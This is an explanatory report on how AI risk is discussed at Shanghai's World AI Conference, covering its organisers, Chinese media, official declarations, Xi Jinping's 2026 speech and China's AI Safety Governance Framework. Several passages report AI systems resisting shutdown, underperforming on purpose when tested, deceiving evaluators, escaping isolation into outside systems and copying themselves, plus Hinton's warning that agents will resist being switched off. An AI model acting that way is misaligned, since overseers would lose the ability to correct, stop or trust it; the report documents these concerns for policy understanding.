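# AI risk warnings at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

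## The conference, its organisers and the Chinese media that cover it

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC, 世界人工智能大会) is a trade fair and political meeting held in Shanghai every year since 2018. Companies exhibit robots, chips and language models. Ministers, Nobel laureates and, in 2026, China's leader Xi Jinping have spoken there. Scientists and officials have also used it to warn about dangers from advanced AI. Two common claims are that WAIC is the main place in China where people voice these warnings and that state broadcasters cut them from their coverage. Judging either claim requires knowing who owns the event, what happens in its different rooms, and which outlets cover it for which audiences.

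### Origins and ownership

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces the conference to that plan and its targets, which were for AI to become a new source of growth by 2020, for major technical breakthroughs in AI by 2025, and for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2017 Shanghai published its own opinions on carrying out the plan, and the first conference opened the following September. The city's action plan for 2019–2021 gave WAIC a formal role as one of several "hub-type innovation platforms" for gathering resources from around the world.

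The local press treated the conference as an industrial event too. Wenhui Daily's *世界在聆听上海的“未来之声* (2018), from the opening day, mostly describes the specialities of Shanghai's districts: AI driving and smart sensors in Minhang, technology finance in Yangpu, and factory upgrading in Baoshan.

The executive organiser is Donghao Lansheng Group, whose sole shareholder, according to Lingua Sinica, is Shanghai's commission for state-owned assets. The group's listed exhibitions arm, Donghao Lansheng Exhibition Group, runs the conference. Its *2024 年年度报告* (2025) describes turning the WAIC project team into a separate subsidiary with 50 million yuan of capital. The company's exhibition business earns money from stands, tickets and sponsorship. It also organises the Shanghai Marathon and a pet-products fair that took up more floor space than WAIC in 2024. The papers for its May 2026 shareholders' meeting,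 *2025 年年度股东会文件* (2026), include the board's plans to make WAIC more market-based and run it as a year-round business. The organisers therefore have a commercial reason to keep exhibitors happy and, because the city owns the parent group, a reason to present Shanghai as a good place to build AI.

National ministries co-host the conference with Shanghai. USITO's *China’s top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* lists the 2018 co-hosts as the planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the two national academies of science and engineering, and the city. In 2024, nine ministries and agencies co-hosted it with Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024). Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025) lists the Foreign Ministry first among the 2025 co-hosts, which also included the education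 ministry and the central state-assets commission. The Foreign Ministry was not a co-host in 2018 or 2023.

China has another large annual technology conference, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province. The two now overlap in subject matter, and Global Times' *2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit concludes* (2025) describes "embodied AI", meaning robots and vehicles, as the main attraction at Wuzhen too. They differ in who owns them, which Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, two analysts of Chinese technology policy, discussed on the Sinica Podcast (2026) after visiting WAIC. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the Wuzhen conference. WAIC belongs to Shanghai, whose party secretary, Chen Jining, was a very visible host in 2026, and the CAC is one of about ten co-hosts. A city government may allow speakers more freedom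 than a regulator would, but this is only a plausible guess.

### From 2018 to 2026

Xi did not attend the first conference but sent a letter, and Dahe.cn (2018) reported that Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, read it out. In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and Elon Musk talked on stage about where AI was heading, which remains one of the conference's best-known moments. The 2020 edition moved mostly online because of the pandemic.

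In 2024 the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and released the Shanghai Declaration at the opening. Li Qiang, who had read out Xi's letter six years earlier, became the first premier to attend that year. He returned in 2025 and proposed a global governance framework. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the conference in person, and 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

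Thome reads this history as a shift from publicising domestic policy to promoting Chinese ideas of governance abroad. She also notes that the American presence shrank. Musk took part at a high level until 2025, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke that year. None of the prominent Western technologists from earlier conferences came in 2026, although the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave an opening address.

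The event grew quickly by every available measure. The organisers' report on the 2021 edition, WAIC (2021), gives exhibitor numbers and floor area for the early years. *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional article in China Daily, gives attendance for 2018. Later figures come from the operator, the city and the press, including Shanghai Municipal Government (2023), *WAIC closes with record attendance, major AI announcements* (Zhu, 2025), *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) and People's Daily (2026).

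| Year | Exhibitors | Exhibition area (m²) | Visitors | Countries | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 142 | 5,000 | 72,000 guests | over 40 | WAIC; Yuan |
| 2019 | 303 | 17,000 | – | – | WAIC |
| 2021 | 324 | 40,000 | 140,000 | – | WAIC |
| 2023 | over 400 | 50,000 | – | – | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| 2024 | – | 52,000 | 300,000 | – | Donghao Lansheng Exhibition Group |
| 2025 | over 800 | over 70,000 | over 350,000 visits | 73 or 91 | Zhu; Yuan; Donghao Lansheng Exhibition Group |
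| 2026 | over 1,100 | over 100,000 | over 400,000 visits | 102, with international organisations | Shanghai Municipal Government; People's Daily |

The exhibitor and floor-area columns are the most reliable. The visitor column mixes people with visits. People's Daily counted over 400,000 *renci* (人次) in 2026, a unit that counts the same person again on each visit, but China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported this as over 400,000 "on-site visitors". The Sinica Podcast gave a figure of some 200,000 tickets, which would be consistent with that if the average ticket-holder came about twice. Country counts are even less reliable. For 2025, Yuan and the operator both give 1,572 guests, but one says they came from 73 countries and regions and the other says 91. The 2026 total includes international organisations as well as countries.

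### Risk before 2024

Risk was a topic at WAIC from the start, mostly as a matter of law and ethics. Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reported that Xi's letter to the conference that year mentioned "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. Jack Ma told the same opening session that people met this technical revolution with expectation and worry, hope and confusion, according to Fujian University of Technology's collection of speeches, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. He went on to argue that "machine intelligence" would be a better name for the technology.

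In 2021 a governance forum was among the ten most-watched sessions, and the conference released a white paper on trustworthy AI and a blue book on AI and the rule of law. In 2023 Wu Jincheng, the head of the city's economy commission, promised forums on AI governance, the ethics of science and trustworthy AI. He also announced research on risk assessment, the ethics of foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as those behind chatbots) and the law of autonomous driving. He called this approach "agile governance" and described it as prudent but friendly to innovation. Loss of control appears in neither his briefing nor the organisers' 2021 report, though individual speakers may well have raised it.

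### The layers of the conference

A speaker's audience at WAIC depends largely on the session. The opening ceremony ranks highest and is the part that heads of government attend. In 2026 it took place in the Grand Halls (世界会客厅), beside the Huangpu River. A main forum and the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance come next. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the High-Level Meeting in 2026. The plenaries, which are large sessions on a broad theme, rank below these. In 2025 there were two, one on technical advances and one on development and security.

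The forums are far more numerous. Yuan counted about 100 in 2025, including more than ten run by government bodies and others run by UN agencies, universities and research institutes. There were nearly 160 in 2026. Safety was a prominent subject in 2026, from the opening ceremony to the smaller sessions, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. However, more forums covered applications of AI than any other subject, followed by computing power. A premier at the opening and a researcher describing a catastrophic risk at one of the forums both speak "at WAIC", but they reach very different audiences.

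Most ticket-holders come for the exhibition. In 2025 it filled four halls, for core technology, industrial applications, smart devices and business matchmaking. In 2026 robotics took up a whole floor, where a reporter from Sixth Tone watched a machine take six minutes to make a cup of tea. The organisers put intended purchases at the 2026 conference at 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion), and the closing ceremony included contracts for 32 projects in Shanghai.

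The last part of the conference is private. In 2026, officials held dozens of bilateral and multilateral meetings, and founders and engineers gathered after hours at meetups and open-mic sessions. This part is the hardest to assess because there is little public record of it.

### Which outlets report it

The organisers' report on 2021 counted 1,223 outlets covering the conference: 120 central, 92 "key", 248 provincial, 281 city-level and 482 small or medium-sized. Together with social media, they produced about 254,000 items, half of them posts on Weibo, a microblogging platform. These figures come from the event's own promoters and don't describe the content of the coverage, but they do show that a handful of articles can't represent "the Chinese media" at WAIC.

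Central state media, the national outlets of the party-state, have the greatest political weight. The main ones are China Central Television (CCTV), the Xinhua news agency and *People's Daily*. In 2021 *Xinwen Lianbo*, CCTV's flagship evening bulletin, covered the conference three times, and CCTV published 66 further reports.

Shanghai's own state-owned outlets follow the event more closely. They include the business news group Yicai, the online newspaper The Paper (澎湃新闻) and older titles such as Wenhui Daily and Xinmin Evening News. Xinmin Evening News (2025) began its report on the 2025 closing with 32 signed projects worth over 45 billion yuan, then covered 600 million yuan in computing-power vouchers and a new investment fund. The city owns both the conference and these outlets, so their interest in its deals is to be expected.

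Trade and technology media, such as 36Kr and TMTPost, write for investors, engineers and founders. In 2021 the organisers counted 992 articles from 27 industry outlets, and more than 20 special sections on the conference. Unlike an evening bulletin, such outlets have space for a long interview or a near-complete transcript of a technical talk.

Users and news organisations post in the same feeds on social platforms, above all Weibo and WeChat. The organisers also publish there, and their 15 official accounts put out more than 2,000 articles, graphics and videos in 2021. A post about WAIC may therefore be a visitor's opinion, a newspaper's report or the conference's own advertising.

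### Readouts and outward-facing editions

Much of what Chinese outlets report about leaders at WAIC comes from readouts, the official summaries of speeches and meetings. Officials settle the wording, Xinhua or a ministry releases the text, and other outlets publish all or part of it. The readout is often the only public account of a speech or meeting.

Coverage of Xi's 2018 letter shows the process. Xinhua issued the account of the letter. The day after the opening, *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) appeared in English in China Daily, and Dahe.cn, a news site in Henan province, carried some of the same sentences. Three days after the opening, *构筑上海高地 共同推动人工智能造福人类* (Wang, 2018), a commentary in a Shanghai newspaper, repeated the letter's phrases one after another. The practice had not changed by 2026, when a newspaper on the national statistics bureau's website reprinted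 Xinhua's long feature on Xi's speech (Xinhua, 2026). The city's English summary of that year's results lists the Foreign Ministry and the Shanghai government as its sources.

When fifty outlets publish the same sentence about risk, that is evidence of wide distribution, but not that fifty editors each thought the risk important. When a remark is missing from both the readout and a newspaper's report, someone may have decided to leave it out before the newspaper received the text.

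The repetition sends signals within the state. A few weeks after the first WAIC, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who explains that one use of such sessions is to send signals to lower officials. Sacks and Triolo also discussed which phrases from Xi's 2026 speech the bureaucracy would use.

China Daily, Sixth Tone, Shanghai Daily and the English services of Global Times and Yicai choose material for readers abroad, so their reports need separate treatment. In Sixth Tone's report, for example, Brian Tse, the head of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, says experts at the forums feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences. The quotation is good evidence of what people discussed in Shanghai, but showing that anyone read it in Chinese would require a Chinese-language report from a domestic outlet. The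 Overseas Edition of People's Daily is harder to classify because it is published in Chinese and sells subscriptions inside China but is meant for readers abroad.

### *Anquan* and loss of control

Translation adds another difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and only the context shows which danger the speaker has in mind. It can refer to:

- **accidents**, as when the operator's annual report describes cameras that protect *anquan* in the exhibition halls while crews set up and dismantle the stands;
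- **cyberattack**, as in *wangluo anquan*, "cybersecurity", the defence of a power grid's computers against intruders, for instance;
- **public order**, as in *gonggong anquan*, "public safety", which covers matters such as crowd control at a large event;
- **political control**, as in *zhengzhi anquan*, "political security", the protection of Communist Party rule.

An English translation of *anquan* has to choose between "safety" and "security". In 2018 Xi offered to *gonghu anquan* (共护安全) with other countries, literally to "protect *anquan* together", which China Daily printed as "maintain security". A reader of the English might think of armies or hackers, although the Chinese could equally cover unsafe machines. Conversely, a reader might expect a session on "AI *anquan*" to cover the behaviour of advanced models, when it may deal with data leaks or forbidden content.

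Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is narrower. It means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might give an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks with other software, access to its servers. The agent copies itself to outside machines, and the copies keep running after staff order it to stop. A chatbot that gives a wrong or offensive answer has failed, but it is not out of control, because its operators can still switch it off. A criminal's use of an obedient model to design a weapon counts as misuse. Misuse and loss of control are both types of frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

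The concern is fairly new in China. According to Sacks and Triolo, the country's safety specialists have moved from bias and deepfakes towards loss of control and towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shikong*, the Chinese term for "loss of control", also describes a skidding car in everyday use, so a headline about a robot "out of control" may refer only to a faulty motor. The related word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", has long appeared in Chinese technology policy in the phrase *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". Officials have often used that phrase to mean technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so a call for controllable AI may be as much about where the chips come from as about whether people can stop the system.

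## What the official declarations and leaders' speeches say about risk

WAIC has produced three official texts on AI governance since 2024: the Shanghai Declaration, the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the 2026 Chair's Statement. None of them binds governments or companies. Their focus has shifted from data protection and disinformation towards AI agents and attacks on power grids, but none of the English versions contains the phrase "loss of control". Xi Jinping used the phrase in his keynote speech on 17 July 2026, and analysts disagree about what he meant.

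### The Shanghai Declaration, 2024

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance was released at the conference on 4 July 2024, the day Li Qiang opened the event. It is unclear who wrote it. China's State Council (2024) says it was released "at the conference" but doesn't name the issuer. The English version, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), uses "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide" without identifying the "we". Thome refers to "signatories", but the text carries no names. The declaration ends by looking forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry, which would be odd if they had already signed it. It sets no deadlines and assigns no organisation to carry it out.

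Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes the Declaration as a way to extend and implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The wording supports her, as both documents contain the same list of dangerous users: terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime. The 2023 Initiative also asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible about military AI, but the Declaration does not mention military use, and neither do the WAIC texts of 2025 and 2026.

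One of the Declaration's five sections is about safety. It has five paragraphs, compared with seven in the section on promoting development. The safety section begins with data security and privacy, then moves to hacking, malware, the manipulation of public opinion, disinformation and criminal use. The Declaration calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It encourages countries to set up ethical review and testing based on risk level, but "in light of their national conditions", so each government would decide how strict to be. It comes closest to addressing loss of control when it refers to "human decision-making and supervision" as the basis for managing AI risks.

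The Declaration also promises to raise public awareness of AI safety. The later texts contain no such promise, although the 2025 plan mentions public AI literacy.

Li Qiang's speech that day is known mainly through official summaries. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), begins with Xi's 2018 letter and its remarks on how AI was changing the economy and daily life. China Daily listed Li's three suggestions: cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits of AI more widely, and finally, strengthen governance to ensure "the benevolence of intelligence".

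### The Action Plan, 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out on 26 July 2025, again on the opening day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full English text on its website (*Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025), but the conference was the publisher. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also says that the plan was issued in WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had identified which government bodies would carry it out. The plan has no signatories, and its drafters "call on all parties" to act.

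One of the plan's thirteen points, the tenth, is devoted to safety. The preamble refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges", but the points give few examples. They mention misuse, leaks of personal data, algorithmic bias and energy use, but not terrorism, hacking or disinformation, which were all in the Declaration a year earlier.

The plan describes its measures in more detail than the dangers. The tenth point covers timely risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing and evaluation, shared information about threats, and emergency response. It also calls for more research spending and for AI that is easier to interpret, so that engineers can work out why a model produced a given output. Other points propose technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and platforms through which countries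 could recognise one another's assessments. Mutual recognition could spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market, but it would require governments to trust foreign testers, and the plan has no procedure for that.

Li's speech the same morning was more direct about human control of AI. According to the official summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Li said that the risks of AI had drawn widespread attention and that countries urgently needed a consensus on balancing development and safety. He also said that humanity should harness and control the technology however it evolved. Governance was again the last of his three suggestions. *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (Bailey and Lin, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, led with the security risks, giving the warning more prominence than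 the summary did. Officials never published the full speech, which went further into some of these topics, according to Concordia AI, whose staff attended.

Ministers from over 30 countries and organisations met at the same conference. There the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and gaps in access to AI as major challenges. For much of official China, being shut out of AI is itself one of the dangers. (The scientists' "Shanghai Consensus" of the same week, on AI systems that deceive people, is a separate document from the Declaration, despite the similar name.)

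### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's main announcement in 2025 was a proposal for WAICO, tentatively based in Shanghai. Its official aims were cooperation on innovation, inclusive development, and coordinated governance, which closely matched his 2024 suggestions. Xi and a vice foreign minister promoted the idea abroad that autumn, but details were still sparse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

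Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The agreement is the only WAIC document from these three years that governments are known to have signed, and safety is a small part of its published aims. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) describes the purpose as guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable" direction, but the passage on WAICO in the 2026 conference's Chair's Statement is mostly about helping developing countries build, use and govern AI. Xi likewise presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

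WAICO could still take up safety later. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2026, names it as a platform for international work on AI safety. But it may not have much influence. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), Kendra Schaefer, the consultancy's head of technology policy research, described China's record with such organisations as patchy and pointed to the number of Chinese-led platforms that had been abandoned.

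### The Chair's Statement, 2026

WAIC 2026 issued a chair's statement, which by diplomatic custom is the host's own account of a meeting and doesn't require participants to agree on the wording. Representatives of more than 100 countries and organisations attended, but that doesn't make them parties to the statement. The English text carried by the Chinese news site Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has fifteen points. The first five cover innovation, industrial uses, open source, data and energy. The seventh to the tenth deal directly with security risks.

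These four passages are the most specific on risk in any of the conference's texts. The eighth point covers the threat frontier models pose to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Under this point, leading AI companies should proceed "with prudence", fit large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. The ninth covers AI agents, which should have clear limits on what they may decide, a traceable record of what they do, and a way to raise an alert. The tenth returns to terrorists and organised crime and adds crisis management "on a global scale".

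The passage on infrastructure may reflect fear of American models as much as fear of AI in general. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard (2026), quotes an article that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published that September. Chen warned that two advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. A government with that worry would have reason to want prudence from "global leading AI enterprises".

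On the same day as Xi's speech, the planning commission and other departments issued a separate plan for international cooperation. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The CAC, the internet regulator, released an initiative on governing AI agents.

The table compares the three texts with Xi's speech.

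| | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Chair's Statement, 2026 | Xi's keynote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hacking, disinformation, terrorism, organised crime | Misuse in general, with traceability as a remedy | Terrorism, organised crime; threats to critical infrastructure | Abuse and malicious use in general |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | Absent as a phrase; limits on what agents may do | Named once, near the end |
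| Testing | Testing according to risk level; shared practice | A testing and evaluation system; mutual recognition of assessments | Absent; monitoring and risk warning | Absent; monitoring and early warning |
| Emergency response | Absent | Included, with shared information on threats | Included, with global crisis management | Included |
| Human control | "Human decision-making and supervision" | "Controllability" only | AI always under human control | AI always under human control |
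| Space given to safety | 1 of 5 sections | 1 of 13 points | 4 of 15 points | 1 of 4 main observations, and parts of two later passages |

Although human control became more prominent, testing dropped out: the texts of 2024 and 2025 mention it, but neither text of 2026 does. Testing can prevent the release of a dangerous system that monitoring would detect only once it was running. None of the four texts mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a standard concern among specialists in frontier AI risk.

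### What Xi said

Unlike Li's 2025 speech, Xi's is available in full. A provincial foreign affairs office posted the Chinese and English side by side, under the title *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*. Early in the speech, Xi (2026) asked four questions. The first was how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, and the second was how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions.

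Xi then made four observations, the second of which was about risk. He said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. They should build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse, and keep AI under human control at all times. At the end of the same paragraph, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) gave as context the American-led restrictions that block China's access to some advanced technology. The paragraph therefore uses *anquan* to cover both the behaviour of machines and a trade dispute.

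Xi mentions "loss of control" near the end, and the official English loses some of the Chinese meaning. In the English, he asks countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence follows the pattern "the more ... the more": the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold to a beneficial direction, the more precisely they must judge the degree of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (防范失控). The Chinese links speed and danger more clearly. It also makes the qualification clearer, since judging regulation "precisely" can mean not having too much of it.

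In his speech, Xi made several promises on development: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He gave no figures for safety and made no comparable promise to fund safety research or create a body to test models.

The speech still goes clearly further than Xi's earlier statements. His 2018 letter listed security among several "new issues", and the 2023 Initiative mentioned risks that are hard to foresee. In November 2024 he agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found that he had warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but in reference to future technologies as a whole. She considers the WAIC speech his first known use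 of the term for AI specifically.

Other Chinese officials had given similar warnings earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Xi instead compared AI to a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily.

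### Whether Xi was talking about alignment

Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. "Control" in Chinese policy can be political as well as technical, and an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, seemed to widen its meaning further to include preserving human judgement and power. She acknowledges that the word "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of the models themselves, which would be some evidence of concern about alignment.

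Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that human control in China effectively means control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

Xi's terms come from a classification that Chinese regulators were already using. Since 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. According to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, whose account is reported in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, the first version covered inherent risks and risks in application, and the second added "secondary" risks such as effects on jobs and ethics. Xi's speech also covers application risks, since it mentions abuse and malicious use, the regulators' main examples of that category.

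Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. It shows what the regulators put into each category. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the inherent risks include poor alignment in training, which leaves a model without reliable safety rules. They also include models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse commands. A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports:

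- models that altered or disabled a shutdown script and went on working after a user told them to stop;
- models that lowered their own performance once they detected a test;
- models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test results.

An alignment researcher anywhere would recognise that list. But "inherent" also covers invented facts, biased data, badly labelled training examples and even the loss of foreign chips through export controls. The possibility that AI escapes human control altogether comes under "secondary" risks, beside damage to society, culture and the environment. (The framework's own English table of contents translates the same Chinese word, 衍生, once as "secondary" and once as "derivative".)

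This answers part of Arcesati's doubt, since China's regulators were clearly writing about alignment failures by September. It is weaker evidence of what Xi had in mind in July, because OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that same month, and the framework could reflect what came out afterwards. Chinese experts also disagree about the urgency. Some months before the speech, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

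Chatham House is right about who would exercise control in practice, because the CAC oversees the framework and many of the rules. The technical concern can still be sincere, since a model that disables its own shutdown script is a problem for party officials too.

### A change of posture, and the rules that followed

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift of posture. She says leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. The published speeches support her account, since Li left governance until last in both years and Xi put risk second. Lu attributes the change to China's technical progress. She argues that now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing gains by showing foreign governments that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether this is strategic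 or opportunistic.

Her explanation fits the leaders better than it fits the bureaucracy. In July 2024 a plenum of the party's Central Committee made oversight of AI safety a national priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year, notes that the plenum's resolution placed it alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, emphasised forward-looking prevention, according to *AI Policy in China*. The first Framework, published that September, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. All this came before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that made it known abroad.

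The phrase 防范失控, "preventing loss of control", followed a similar path. It appeared in a principle in the second Framework in September 2025, ten months before Xi used it in Shanghai. Officials then repeated it with his authority behind it. The third Framework reproduces nearly word for word his sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and its preface includes a promise to look for answers to his questions. On 15 September, when reporters asked about warnings from American researchers, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the speech. His English, as given in PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), is closer to Xi's Chinese than the official translation is, with countries urged to "calibrate" regulation and "promptly" strengthen safeguards.

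Schaefer focuses more on regulation than on rhetoric. She expects tighter rules, especially more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. She also expects China to keep supporting open source, because its freely available models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She thinks Xi values stability over any near-term gain.

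Events by the autumn partly support her. Reuters reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the agency would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 among its September headlines. In late October it reported on new export controls for AI, describing them in its headline as "not the end of open weight" (models whose parameters anyone can download). Open source has so far survived, as she predicted.

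But much of the tightening had started before Xi spoke. In May the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that already named "operational loss of control". It requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and leaves the final decision to users. Binding rules on AI companions took effect two days before the speech. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes them as softer overall than the draft but stricter on children. The speech may have sped up work already under way, but the order of events doesn't show that it caused the tightening.

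The new Framework is not a law either. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second version as non-binding, though a possible preview of standards and regulations. The third version still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), though it also calls for research into shared principles for catastrophic risk and warns about AI that improves itself. A comprehensive AI law was in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* found no official draft. Lu's summary that China concentrates on applications and asks fairly little of foundation model developers was still a reasonable description in the autumn.

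### Whether it was an offer to cooperate

The most hopeful reading comes from a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. MIRI sees the speech as the latest sign that China is willing to coordinate on AI. Xi did call for a global framework based on consensus and a bigger role for the United Nations. MIRI also notes that China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, which is a firmer commitment than any of the WAIC declarations.

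MIRI quotes the speech selectively, though. It joins the "staggering speed" of AI to "loss of control" by cutting the words between them about beneficial development and precise governance. It also omits the complaint about national security, which was aimed at the country MIRI most wants China to cooperate with. Several other entries in the memo come from scientists, including Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, whose views are much starker than anything Xi has said in public.

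China has shown that it is willing to talk about AI with the United States, but there is less evidence that it is willing to accept limits. The two countries launched a dialogue on AI in May, and it was still under way after Xi met President Donald Trump in the autumn. Xi's speech did not set red lines for developers, call for a pause, or propose a way for countries to check what others are doing. Reuters noted in September that China had not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic had, and that its government was pushing to bring AI into every industry. The government has delayed products before. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, but that decision applied to China's own market and needed no agreement with other countries.

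## What Geoffrey Hinton and other speakers said on stage

Scientists at WAIC have described the risk of losing control of AI more bluntly than any Chinese leader has. The best-known warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said at the main forum on 26 July 2025 that AI agents would try to survive, seek more control and talk people out of switching them off. Hinton, a British-born computer scientist, helped to develop neural networks in the 1980s. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, and nearly all of today's AI relies on them. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

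### Hinton's appearances in Shanghai

Hinton gave the first keynote of the main forum. He stood throughout because back trouble makes it almost impossible for him to sit, according to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) reports that he held a public conversation the same day with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, at a plenary mainly about using AI in the sciences. Concordia AI also lists him as a participant in the plenary on development and safety. During the visit he signed a joint statement by scientists and met senior officials in private.

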